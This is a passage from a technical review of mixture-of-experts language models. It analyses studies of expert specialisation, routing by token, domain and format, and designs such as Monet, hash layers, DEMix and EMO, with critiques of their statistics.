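| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 |

A dense model has only 16 to 36 layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens. Small test sets give noisy scores, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If a hundred experts all had a true accuracy of 85%, the highest score on 78 tokens would be about 95%. This bias applies if Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert by its score on the same test tokens, and it grows with sparsity, as the reported advantage does.

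Filtering tokens by route can also inflate probe scores. Herbst and colleagues balanced the two classes before they removed the tokens that the router had sent elsewhere. If nothing restored the balance afterwards, a probe that always predicts the positive class would get an F1 score of 0.95 on an expert that received 90% positive examples. Routing may also hide a neuron's other meanings. A neuron that responds to both French words and closing brackets would look like a perfect bracket detector in an expert that receives only code. This helps someone trying to interpret the model, because the neuron is unambiguous on the inputs it actually receives. But that clarity would come from the routing, and the neuron itself could be as polysemantic as one in a dense layer.

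OLMo-7B and OLMoE also differ in ways besides routing. They come from separate training runs on different data, and a layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons while an OLMoE expert has 1,024. A better control would divide each dense layer's neurons into as many groups as the MoE model has experts, and test each group only on the tokens that the corresponding expert received. If the gap persisted, selection and filtering could not explain it. Training a dense and a sparse model on the same data would then test whether routing explains the gap.

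### Top-k against fully soft routing

Changing only the routing rule while keeping the experts' design fixed gives a more controlled test of sparsity. *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) compares top-k routing with fully soft routing, in which every expert runs on every token, as in the 1991 mixtures. It separately measures what the experts compute and which hidden states they work on.

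For the computation, he uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. He averages it over many inputs for each expert, then takes the cosine similarity between two experts' averages. For the hidden states, he compares two experts' sets of main directions by the angles $\theta_m$ between them, much as Tian and colleagues did, but with five directions per expert and each state weighted by the expert's gate weight:

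$$d_G = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{5} \theta_m^2}$$

This distance is 0 for identical sets and 3.51 for perpendicular ones.

In trained models, the experts' functions had little in common, but their hidden states overlapped. The average similarity of the experts' Jacobians was 0.03 to 0.09 in Mixtral and almost exactly zero in Qwen1.5-MoE, which runs 4 of 60 routed experts per token. The average distance between hidden states ranged from 2.06 to 2.69 in both models. A distance of 2.5 corresponds to five angles of 64 degrees each.

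Unrelated random matrices of this size also have a similarity of about zero, so experts that start from different random weights would score about the same before any training. Low similarity therefore shows that the experts aren't copies of one another, but not that training made them different. Distances around 2.5 do indicate overlap, because random sets of five directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that experts receive similar inputs and can still be useful together.

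Liu then trained two three-layer transformers on WikiText, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, each with eight experts per layer. One used top-2 routing, which runs two experts per token, and the other used soft routing, which runs all eight. The average distance between the experts' hidden states was 2.46 with top-2 routing and 0.48 with soft routing. The smaller distance is equivalent to angles of about 12 degrees. Some experts' Jacobians also became strongly aligned under soft routing, while the Jacobians stayed dissimilar under top-2 routing.

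The drop in distance is partly a result of how distance is measured. Under soft routing, all experts receive the same hidden states, and only the routing weights differ. If those weights are fairly even, the main directions must be nearly the same. The Jacobian result is more informative, because two experts can compute different things from identical inputs.

*Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (Liu, 2025), an earlier study by the same researcher, complicates that result. With random synthetic inputs, average similarity was low under both routing rules. On WikiText, soft routing barely changed the average (0.07, against −0.04 with top-k) but more than doubled the standard deviation (0.56, against 0.24). Similarities can't exceed 1, so a mean of 0.07 with that much spread requires some strongly negative values, and some pairs of softly routed experts must have responded to the same change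 in opposite ways. One would expect this from the blended loss, which lets experts' errors cancel, and it differs from all the experts becoming alike.

The experiments on text used very small models, and neither study measured individual features. The two studies support the premise that a selective learning signal helps experts develop separate functions, but they don't show that activating fewer experts leads to cleaner neurons.

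### Designs with very many experts

Even with hundreds of experts, each expert has to represent many features. Lasy and colleagues argue that it is better for an expert to handle unrelated topics than related ones, because superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. The model can therefore benefit from handling recipes and tax law, for example, in the same expert.

To test this, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted the router's choice of each expert and sorted all these features into about 50 groups by meaning. An average expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. Features from a single-subject expert would all fall into one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, then, an expert's features were more closely related than chance would produce, but they still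 covered many subjects.

If crowding is the cause, using many more experts should relieve it, but ordinary designs can't add very many. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists the overheads that grow with the number of experts, including scoring them, loading their weights and sending tokens between chips. Each expert also gets fewer tokens per step, and the many small matrix multiplications use the hardware inefficiently.

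Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, avoid storing separate experts by assembling them from parts. Each layer has 512 first halves, which read the hidden state, and 512 second halves, which write the output. Any first half $i$ can join any second half $j$, giving $512^2 = 262{,}144$ experts:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) + b^2_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts. PEER, an earlier design whose experts have a single neuron each, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer for a million experts at a hidden-state size of 2,048. A second version of Monet, which Park and colleagues call vertical, instead divides each expert's neurons into a left and a right group and recombines those.

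The experts in Monet are much less independent than you might expect from their number. In the first version, 512 experts share each first half, so they detect exactly the same things in the hidden state and differ only in what they write. Monet also saves less computation than an ordinary MoE, because it evaluates all the halves together and sets the weights of the unselected ones to zero.

Park and colleagues trained both versions, along with dense models of slightly smaller total size, on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

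| Size (dense / Monet) | Dense | Monet, left and right groups | Monet, first and second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The better version of Monet lost up to one percentage point of accuracy, and up to 1.7 points with five worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, Park and colleagues inserted SAEs into Gemma 2 2B, a dense model from Google, so that it computed with the SAEs' reconstructions. Its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 47.3% when the SAEs replaced the outputs of its feed-forward layers, and to 33.7% when they replaced the hidden states between layers. Monet lost far less accuracy, but researchers who use SAEs only to read a model don't have to leave them in place, so the model loses none.

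Park and colleagues report that their experts have narrow, readable roles, and that they could remove a subject, a programming language or toxic output by switching off groups of experts, with little harm to other abilities. Their examples show that a narrow expert can still be hard to describe. The highest-scoring tokens for an expert they label "Chemical Compounds" include parts of HClO and SO₂, but also the F in "Formula F1" and "Formula F2". This suggests that the expert responds at least partly to short codes of letters and digits.

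Monet is trained with one loss that rewards confident routing and another that rewards even use of the experts, so the number of experts may not be the only reason they are readable. The router also selects several first halves and several second halves, and runs every pairing of them. *Monet Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, proposes training a version in which each routing head picks one expert, then testing how well switching experts on and off steers the model. With several heads, the layer could still combine different concepts for the same token.

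## What experts in trained language models respond to

Researchers have given at least five different accounts of what the experts in trained MoE models do, sometimes for the same model. Much, but not all, of the disagreement arises because they studied different units, ranging from single neurons to groups of experts, and different kinds of text.

### Topic, syntax and token identity

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) examined which of Mixtral's experts received tokens from different parts of the Pile, such as scientific papers and code, and found little difference between topics. It concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. *OpenMoE* (2024) reported that the choice of expert in the OpenMoE models depends mainly on the token's identity and hardly on its context. *OLMoE* described experts in the OLMoE model with clear preferences for certain domains and vocabulary.

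Differences in training may explain part of this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think Mixtral's experts differ so little because its developers probably made them by copying a trained dense network. They attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training, since the experts that gpt-oss-20b uses for "apple" in later layers do vary with context.

Lasy and colleagues measured how well token identity predicts which experts gpt-oss-20b selects. For each token in the vocabulary, they recorded the experts it most often activates, then predicted those experts on new text. They also made predictions from the current and previous token together, and from the SAE features of the hidden state. The table gives the F1 scores. Predicting that every expert is selected would score about 0.22.

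| Information used | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Current and previous token | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

In layer 4, two tokens predict the chosen experts almost as well as the SAE features do. By layer 12 they do much worse, so the router must be using more of the context. Token identity is a better predictor in OLMoE, where the current token alone scored 0.56 in layer 11 and the SAE features scored 0.74. The OpenMoE account of routing by token identity therefore fits some models and layers much better than others.

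Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, they divided the part's share of the expert's tokens by the part's share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means no preference. A few experts had strong preferences for code from GitHub or papers from arXiv, but most ratios were at or slightly below 1. Lasy and colleagues count this as evidence against domain specialists, because a layer divided neatly by domain would have many ratios near 0 and a few very high ones.

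The result rules out a neat division of the Pile among the experts, but a partial division is still possible. If a layer uses its experts equally, the ratios for each part of the Pile must average 1, so a few high ratios can be hard to notice among many slightly low ones. For example, if 3 of the 32 experts received code at four times the usual rate, the other 29 would average 0.69, and most ratios in a plot would still be fairly close to 1.

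### The same experts in every domain

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, doubt that experts specialize much by domain. They examined OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two shared experts and runs 6 of its 64 routed experts per token. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. Then they ranked each layer's experts by their average routing weight in each domain.

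The rankings hardly changed from one domain to the next. In OLMoE, two domains' lists of the top eight experts differed on average by less than one expert. Wang, Xu and colleagues took the experts that were in the top eight in more than 80% of domains and picked those that best combined a high rank with a steady one. They call this group a standing committee. It has one to five members, depending on the layer, and receives between 14% and 71% of the layer's routing weight.

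In the detailed results, the committees have more than half of the routing weight in 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 layers, 5 of Qwen3's 48 and none of OLMoE's 16, although the abstract says they capture the majority. Their shares also follow almost directly from their sizes. If a layer always ran the same eight experts with equal weights, any three of them would have 37.5% of the weight, and OLMoE's three-member committees have 44%. Committee members therefore get only a little more weight than the other experts on the list. More surprisingly, the list itself barely changes.

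Where the routing was measured may explain much of this. Wang, Xu and colleagues record it at the last token of each question unless they state otherwise. MMLU prompts usually end with "Answer:". If theirs did too, the router received nearly the same token every time, just before the model chose a letter from A to D. The same experts could then run for both law and chemistry because they specialise in answering multiple-choice questions.

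OLMoE's training also makes it unlikely that the same committee of experts dominates on all text. It included a load-balancing loss, which pushes each of the 64 experts towards an equal share of the load, about 1.6%. On MMLU, one first-layer expert receives 21.5% of the routing weight. Unless balancing failed badly, that expert must run much less on other text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web pages in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. They again found small committees that were stable across the groups. In the 14 layers they report, the committees for web text have 28 members in total, and only 8 of these also belong to the MMLU committee of the same layer. Random groups of the same sizes would share about one member, so some experts recur more often than chance would predict. Still, most of the committee changes with the kind of text, which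 is hard to reconcile with a fixed core.

Zhou and colleagues found independent evidence that format matters. They compared the neurons most important for multiple-choice questions with those most important for free-form text on the same subject or in the same language. Two samples in the same format shared 61–67% of these neurons on average, while samples in different formats shared 35%. A study that uses only multiple-choice questions can easily mistake experts that respond to the format for experts that every domain needs.

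The committees matter on MMLU. When Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2, 9% for layer 10 and 3% for layer 26. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than 35%. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with blocking other experts that run equally often. With the layer 26 committee blocked, the model got only about 5% of the questions it still answered right, whereas guessing among four options would get 25%. Blocking may therefore have damaged the model's ability to give an answer in the expected form more than its knowledge.

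They also propose that committees handle reasoning and syntax while other experts hold domain knowledge. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms had no stable experts. But a word counted only if it activated the same expert in at least three domains, so a chemical symbol that appears only in chemistry questions can't count, even if one expert handles it every time.

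### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that unrelated texts can activate nearly the same experts, even when the texts are long. They gave gpt-oss-20b a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, and a 2,500-token Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. The two texts activated nearly identical experts in the later layers. As the model answered the exam question, the experts it activated became less similar to those for the passage.

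They then ran the model on a single handwritten paragraph and kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. On prompts about four topics, prediction error rose by less than 10%. It rose much more when the text also included answers, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written them. The 20 experts removed from each layer had looked unnecessary only because the first test contained no answers.

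Their explanation is that gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with the same fixed text, and its last layers prepare to produce that text while the model processes the prompt. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a Baidu model that does not write out its reasoning before answering, showed no comparable effect. The effect was also weaker in gpt-oss-20b without the chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking. These results support a similar explanation of the standing committees, because a model prepares its next words at the end of a prompt.

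A prompt doesn't reliably predict which experts the model will use for its answer, either. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, another MoE model, pairs of requests that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain, the style of explanation or the language of the solution. While the model processed the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. While it generated the answers, expert use stayed similar within some pairs but diverged sharply within others. The early match is less surprising than the later differences because the paired prompts were similar by design.

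For their best-known result, they took 30 math questions from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament for school students, along with solutions written by 60 language models, and ran the solutions through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of all selections. They compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Similarity was about 60% both for different models' solutions to the same question and for the same model's solutions to different questions. Only repeated solutions to the same question by the same model were clearly more similar.

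The 60% figure means little by itself. If a layer used all its experts almost equally, each set would contain about 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of 67%. The comparison between conditions is more informative, since it shows that who wrote a solution affects expert use about as much as which problem it solves, perhaps because models differ in style, notation and length.

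All the solutions were about competition mathematics, however, so even the "different questions" came from the same domain. The experiment shows that routing does not distinguish one mathematics problem from another, but an expert could still be used more for mathematics than for law. In the earlier comparison of whole passages, mathematics and general web text tended to be routed to different experts.

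### One narrow job or many unrelated ones

Herbst and colleagues asked whether a short label can describe what an expert does. They measured an expert's effect on a token by the size of its weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages where this value peaked highest, along with the words that the expert promoted there according to Logit Lens, and asked for a one-sentence label. They labeled all experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

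Many of the labels are very specific. One expert in OLMoE's layer 1 responds to chemical and biological word endings, such as "amine" in "glutamine", and one in a late layer of Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A few labels are closer to domains, such as patents and legal citations for an expert in OLMoE's layer 4. Based on these labels, Herbst and colleagues see experts as fine-grained task specialists whose tasks may or may not stay within one domain.

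To check each label, a second language model read ten passages on which the expert was active and ten on which other experts in the layer were active, and judged which passages fit the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. However, the passages for the expert came from among its strongest responses, as did those used to write the label. The scores therefore show that the labels describe the experts' strongest responses, but do not establish what the experts do on the many tokens where their output is smaller.

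Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences that a language model had written from the labels. In a sentence with the phrase "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert should respond to "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the labelled expert contributed the most to the expected word or was at least among the top eight contributors. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert and its effect was positive.

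The router consistently chose the labelled experts on sentences written for them, and often ranked them first, which is the stronger evidence that they are selective. It also left them out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, but that doesn't show selectivity, because it leaves out an average OLMoE expert 87.5% of the time.

Lasy and colleagues start from the features that predict routing and reach a different conclusion. Under their superposed specialisation hypothesis, each expert serves a collection of fine-grained features with little in common. Under the alternative they consider, the domain specialisation hypothesis, related features share an expert. One expert in their data responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components. They expect such bundles partly because of the superposition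 argument described earlier, and partly because narrow balance scopes spread each domain over many experts.

To find an expert's features, they calculate how far it is from losing its place among the top $k$. Let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The margin of expert $i$, and the part of it that comes from SAE feature $f$, are

$$m_i = z_i - \tau_i, \qquad s_{if} = c_f\, d_f^{\top}\, \nabla_x m_i$$

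where $c_f$ is the feature's activity and $d_f$ its direction in the hidden state. In the worked example with four experts, the hidden state was $(1, 2)$ and the scores were 2, 1, −1 and 0. Expert 2 had the second place, with a margin of 1 over expert 4. Suppose a feature with direction $(0, 1)$ has an activity of 2. It contributes 2 to the margin, so without it the margin would be −1. Removing the feature does change the scores to 1, 0, −1 and 1, and expert 4 takes the place.

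Lasy and colleagues score each feature for each expert by averaging the feature's positive contributions over tokens that the expert processes, then subtracting the average over tokens that it doesn't. As described earlier, an average expert's 20 highest-scoring features fall into about 11 of 50 groups of meaning. A single-subject expert's would all fall into 1 group, and 20 features chosen at random would fall into 16.6 on average.

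The prediction of one group is very strict, since a domain like law could easily cover several of the 50 groups, such as court names, contracts and citations. If an expert drew its 20 features evenly from $g$ groups, they would occupy $g\,(1 - (1 - 1/g)^{20})$ of those groups on average. That formula gives 10.8 for 14 groups and 11.2 for 15. By this estimate, a typical expert draws on a little under a third of all the groups, which is too broad for what people would call a domain but far from everything.

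The chance level is also uncertain, because 16.6 assumes equally large groups. With unequal groups, random features would fall in the large ones more often and occupy fewer groups, so the chance level would be closer to the measured values. Shuffling the selected features among the experts would give a fairer baseline.

The count could also be affected by a rule that Lasy and colleagues use, which assigns each feature to at most one expert, the one for which it scores highest. OLMoE runs eight experts on every token, so a feature for legal citations probably helps to select several of them. If two experts both handled law, the rule would divide the legal features between them, and weaker features on other subjects would fill the rest of each list, making both experts look more mixed than they are. But the rule also keeps a general feature from appearing on many experts' lists, so its net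 effect is hard to predict without repeating the count.

Their other evidence for bundles is less specific. When predicting experts in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.28 if allowed only one SAE feature per token, 0.62 with 8 and 0.79 with 128. An expert devoted to a single domain could show the same pattern, since recognising a domain may take many features, and whether an expert is selected also depends on the other experts' scores.

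### Testing the two kinds of description

Lasy and colleagues tested explanations from both approaches on the same task. Given an explanation, a language model had to decide whether the highlighted tokens in a passage had gone to the expert. The correct answer was "yes" for only 15% of passages, roughly the rate at which an expert runs, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26.

| Source of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
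|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tokens, without a language model | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| SAE features that predict routing | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The second row uses Herbst and colleagues' method. Its low scores are consistent with the scores above 0.8 in their own test, because F1 depends on the share of passages that are positive. Half the passages in their test were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. Suppose a judge using a label classifies 80% of positive and 80% of negative passages correctly. With ten of each, the F1 score is 0.80. With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, the judge accepts 12 of the positives but also 17 negatives, and the score falls to 0.55. Lasy and colleagues also used less extreme positive passages and a stricter judge.

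The change in task matters more than the change in score. The new test is about when the router selects an expert, while Herbst and colleagues' labels describe where the expert has the largest effect. For 19% of OLMoE experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero on this test. Such an expert may still do the job its label describes, but the router evidently sends it many other tokens.

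The winning explanations are also long lists. Each draws on 45 features per expert, and one for an expert in gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, technical notation (including code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terms), the endings of brand names, and electronic components. An average score of 0.49 means that even such lists leave much of the routing unexplained. The judge seems reasonable, since its judgments matched people's 86% of the time on 150 examples, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

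Another measurement by Herbst and colleagues may be better evidence for the bundles than for single jobs. They divided the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the words each expert promotes with the layer's average. In OLMoE's late layers, the score for 5,000 clusters rose far above the score for 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains.

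But an expert with one narrow job should score highly at both resolutions, because its words all lie in one narrow cluster and so also in one broad cluster.

| Words the expert promotes | Score with 10 clusters | Score with 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow cluster only | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| One narrow cluster half the time, otherwise the layer's average | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 500 narrow clusters spread evenly over all broad ones | 0.00 | 0.76 |

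A bundle of unrelated preferences would produce a low score for broad clusters and a high score for narrow ones. The middle row shows that a part-time specialist can also produce a gap, though a smaller one in relative terms. Real clusters are unequal, so this comparison doesn't settle which kind of expert produced a given gap, but the gap is not evidence that each expert has one job.

### Domains at the level of neurons

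The bundle account leaves open whether domains play any part in how the model is organised. Zhou and colleagues looked for domain organisation among individual neurons in six models, and found that samples from the same domain shared far more of the top neurons than samples from different domains.

Part of that could come from the choice of experts, since two samples of code will share neurons just by using the same experts. To check this, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of top neurons in each expert fixed and calculated the overlap expected if those neurons were chosen at random within each expert. The real overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher in each model on average, so it came from particular neurons as well as from shared experts.

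The experts still matter, because each domain's neurons are concentrated in relatively few of them. When Zhou and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons for each domain, a tenth of the experts held 53–84% of that domain's selection. Those could be the same heavily used experts in every domain, so they then considered only neurons selected for exactly one domain. They call an expert enriched for a domain if the domain's share of these neurons is significantly higher in the expert than in the layer. If code accounts for 10% of these neurons in the layer but 50% in an expert (20 of 40), the expert is enriched for code by a factor of five.

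The table gives the results for the top 6.25% of neurons. The last column shows how much larger the enriched experts' share of routing was on new text from their own domain than on text from other domains.

| Model | Experts enriched for a domain | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons in them | Extra routing from their own domain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 26.0 |
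| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 19.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 3.7 |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 13.5 |

The third column is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhou and colleagues picked the enriched experts because they held many of a domain's exclusive neurons, then counted the same neurons again, so the high shares partly result from how the experts were chosen. The routing figures are better evidence because they come from separate documents. In every model except Qwen1.5-MoE, the experts that held a domain's exclusive neurons also received clearly more of that domain's tokens.

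Exclusive neurons are also a minority, making up 28–40% of a domain's top neurons on average. The rest are also top neurons for at least one other domain. Zhou and colleagues' nine domains include Chinese text and both generation and multiple-choice versions of the same subjects. Some of the sharing is therefore between two formats of one subject, and some of the separation may reflect language or format rather than topic.

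### Which accounts conflict

Model differences can't explain all of the disagreement, because Lasy, Herbst, Zhou, and Wang and Xu all studied versions of OLMoE-1B-7B. The findings on standing committees and enriched experts seem to contradict each other most directly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top experts barely changed between MMLU domains, but a domain's enriched experts received a share of the routing 26 points higher on their own domain than on others. The first result comes from the last token of multiple-choice questions, and the second from all the tokens in more varied text. Both can be true if the model uses partly different experts to process different subjects, then the same experts to produce the answer letter.

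An expert can also prefer one domain while serving a bundle of features. It can receive several times the usual amount of code and still spend most of its capacity on other things. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about studies in which removing certain experts affects one ability. Some researchers have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code, and others have turned off a small set of experts to switch a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. These results show that an expert takes part in an ability, but not that it does nothing else. If experts serve bundles of features, neurons inside the same expert should have different preferences.

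The dispute over whether an expert has one job or many is harder to resolve. Herbst and colleagues could still be right about what experts contribute if an expert adds only a small output to most of the tokens outside its labelled job. Lasy and colleagues' test can't rule that out, because it counts every selected token equally. One could sample tokens in proportion to the size of the expert's output and check how many fit the label. If most did, the expert would have one main job despite its mixed inputs, and if few did, the label would describe only the most noticeable part of what it does.

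## Assigning data to sub-networks by rule or label

Some researchers decide in advance which sub-network learns from which data, instead of training a router and then trying to find out what its experts do. Their assignments range from a random table of tokens to labels for a single subject, such as biology. In early comparisons, models with a random table predicted text about as well as models with a learned router. The main benefit of a meaningful assignment is therefore control over where the model stores knowledge, rather than better prediction.

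### A fixed table of tokens

In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the router with a fixed lookup table, a method called hashing. Before training, they assigned every token in the vocabulary to one expert, either at random or to balance the load. The chosen expert received the full hidden state, so its output could depend on context, but context did not affect which expert ran. A token's gradients reached only its own expert and the layers that all tokens share.

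The table compares the perplexity of hashing and the Switch Transformer, which also runs one expert per token but chooses it with a learned router. A dense model with about the same computation per token had a perplexity of 24.90 on the Reddit data.

| Data | Experts | Learned routing | Hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | One layer of 16 | 24.00 | 24.01 |
| Reddit | One layer of 64 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
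| Reddit | One layer of 128 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit | Five layers of 16 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Wikipedia, 8,008-token vocabulary | One layer of 16 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, 267,739-token vocabulary | One layer of 16 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

Hashing also beat BASE, another learned method, throughout training in models with 4.5 billion parameters.

With 64 experts and the smaller vocabulary, each expert handles about 125 tokens that have nothing in common. This is extreme routing specialisation, since no other expert in the layer ever processes those tokens, but an expert's set of tokens can only be described by listing them.

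However, the assignment can't be completely arbitrary. When Roller and colleagues assigned tokens by their position in the sequence, perplexity was 25.07, slightly worse than the dense model's. The extra parameters helped only when each expert received inputs with something useful in common, and assigning tokens by their identity was enough.

Perplexity was worse when each expert received a cluster of similar tokens (23.90) than when the researchers spread each cluster over all the experts (23.17). They suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, which are easier to learn in separate experts. This fits Lasy and colleagues' argument that unrelated features share an expert more easily than related ones. Uneven cluster sizes may also explain part of the difference.

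These results show that an MoE can beat a dense model even when its experts match no human category, but a better division of the data might still help. Roller and colleagues conclude that the learned routers of the time may not have been routing particularly well. In one test, they gave the Switch router the token's identity instead of the hidden state, and perplexity fell from 23.65 to 23.43. That router could in principle have learned the same table that gave a perplexity of 23.16, so at least some of the gap probably came from the difficulty of training a router together with its experts.

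Current routers pick several small experts per token and often balance expert use over many more sequences, so the 2021 comparison may no longer hold. The later evidence is indirect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still picks experts by token identity in its first three MoE layers, and Falke and colleagues' reference router beat learned routing when it fixed the assignment of about half the tokens, but not when it fixed the assignment of all of them. A fixed rule can evidently work well for tokens whose identity is a good enough guide to the computation they need.

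### Experts for labelled domains

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used labels to give each expert a recognisable subject. They trained on eight domains defined by the source of the text, including US court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. In every layer, all tokens of a document went to the expert for its domain. Each expert therefore learned from only one domain, while the attention layers and token embeddings learned from all eight.

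The labels improved prediction mostly in small models. With 125 million parameters active, average perplexity was 18.4, against 20.6 for a dense model. With 1.3 billion, both averaged 13.8, but the results differed widely between domains. The labels lowered perplexity from 13.5 to 12.2 on computer science papers, but raised it from 28.4 to 30.6 on Reddit and from 12.5 to 13.3 on news. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the increases to mixed domains that overlap with others, where a dense model benefits from sharing parameters.

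Each expert predicted its own domain better than any other expert did, but this specialisation was a disadvantage on unfamiliar text. On eight new domains, the best single expert for each had an average perplexity of 21.1 in the largest model, compared with 17.8 for the dense model. Blending the experts lowered their average to 17.0. The blend weights each expert by how well it predicted the preceding text, using Bayes' rule much as the 1991 mixtures did to assign credit for a case. Blending also lowered the average on the original domains from 13.8 to 13.4, but a dense model given a token naming the domain also scored 13.4.

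The clearer benefit of labelled experts is that a developer can remove one and predict what the model will lose. Gururangan and colleagues tested this in their smallest model by switching off one expert at a time. For comparison, they retrained the model with books in place of that expert's domain. The table gives perplexity on that domain.

| Domain | Expert active | Expert removed | Model never trained on the domain |
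|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing a domain's expert raised perplexity 83% as much as never training on the domain. For medical papers the figure was only 65%. Some of the remaining medical knowledge may be in the attention layers and embeddings, which is why Gururangan and colleagues say that removal can't guarantee forgetting. On web pages, the model with the missing expert did worse than the model retrained without web pages, possibly because the retrained model could use its expert for books.

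Later methods train the experts more independently. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) copies a trained model and trains the copies separately on areas such as code and mathematics. It then uses the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts of an MoE, averages the other weights, and fine-tunes the result so that a router can learn to choose experts token by token. The labels determine what each expert learns first, but the router in the final model can send a token from a legal text to the mathematics expert.

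*FlexOlmo* (2025) trains each expert on a different owner's private data, then combines the experts without joint training, using a domain-informed router. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved results by an average of 41% in relative terms. The combined model also did better than an ordinary MoE trained on all the data with the same computation. Owners can later withdraw their data by having their expert left out. Because each private dataset trains separate parameters, this should remove its influence more completely than switching off a DEMix expert, whose data also trained the shared layers.

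### A pool of experts for each document

Labels for broad domains are often ambiguous, and someone has to supply them for all the training data. *EMO* uses document boundaries instead, on the assumption that tokens in one document usually belong to the same domain. The router first averages its probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens and picks the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the document's pool:

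$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router then picks each token's experts only from this pool. Suppose a document's pool is experts 1 and 2, and one of its tokens has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for experts 1, 2 and 3. With one expert per token, the token would normally go to expert 3. Here it goes to expert 2, with a weight of $0.3/(0.1+0.3) = 0.75$. Among the routed experts, only those in a document's pool receive gradients from it, but training determines which documents share a pool.

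The rule conflicts with balancing expert use over a narrow scope, and training was unstable until the researchers balanced it across all chips. They also chose a new pool size at random for each document, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly at other sizes.

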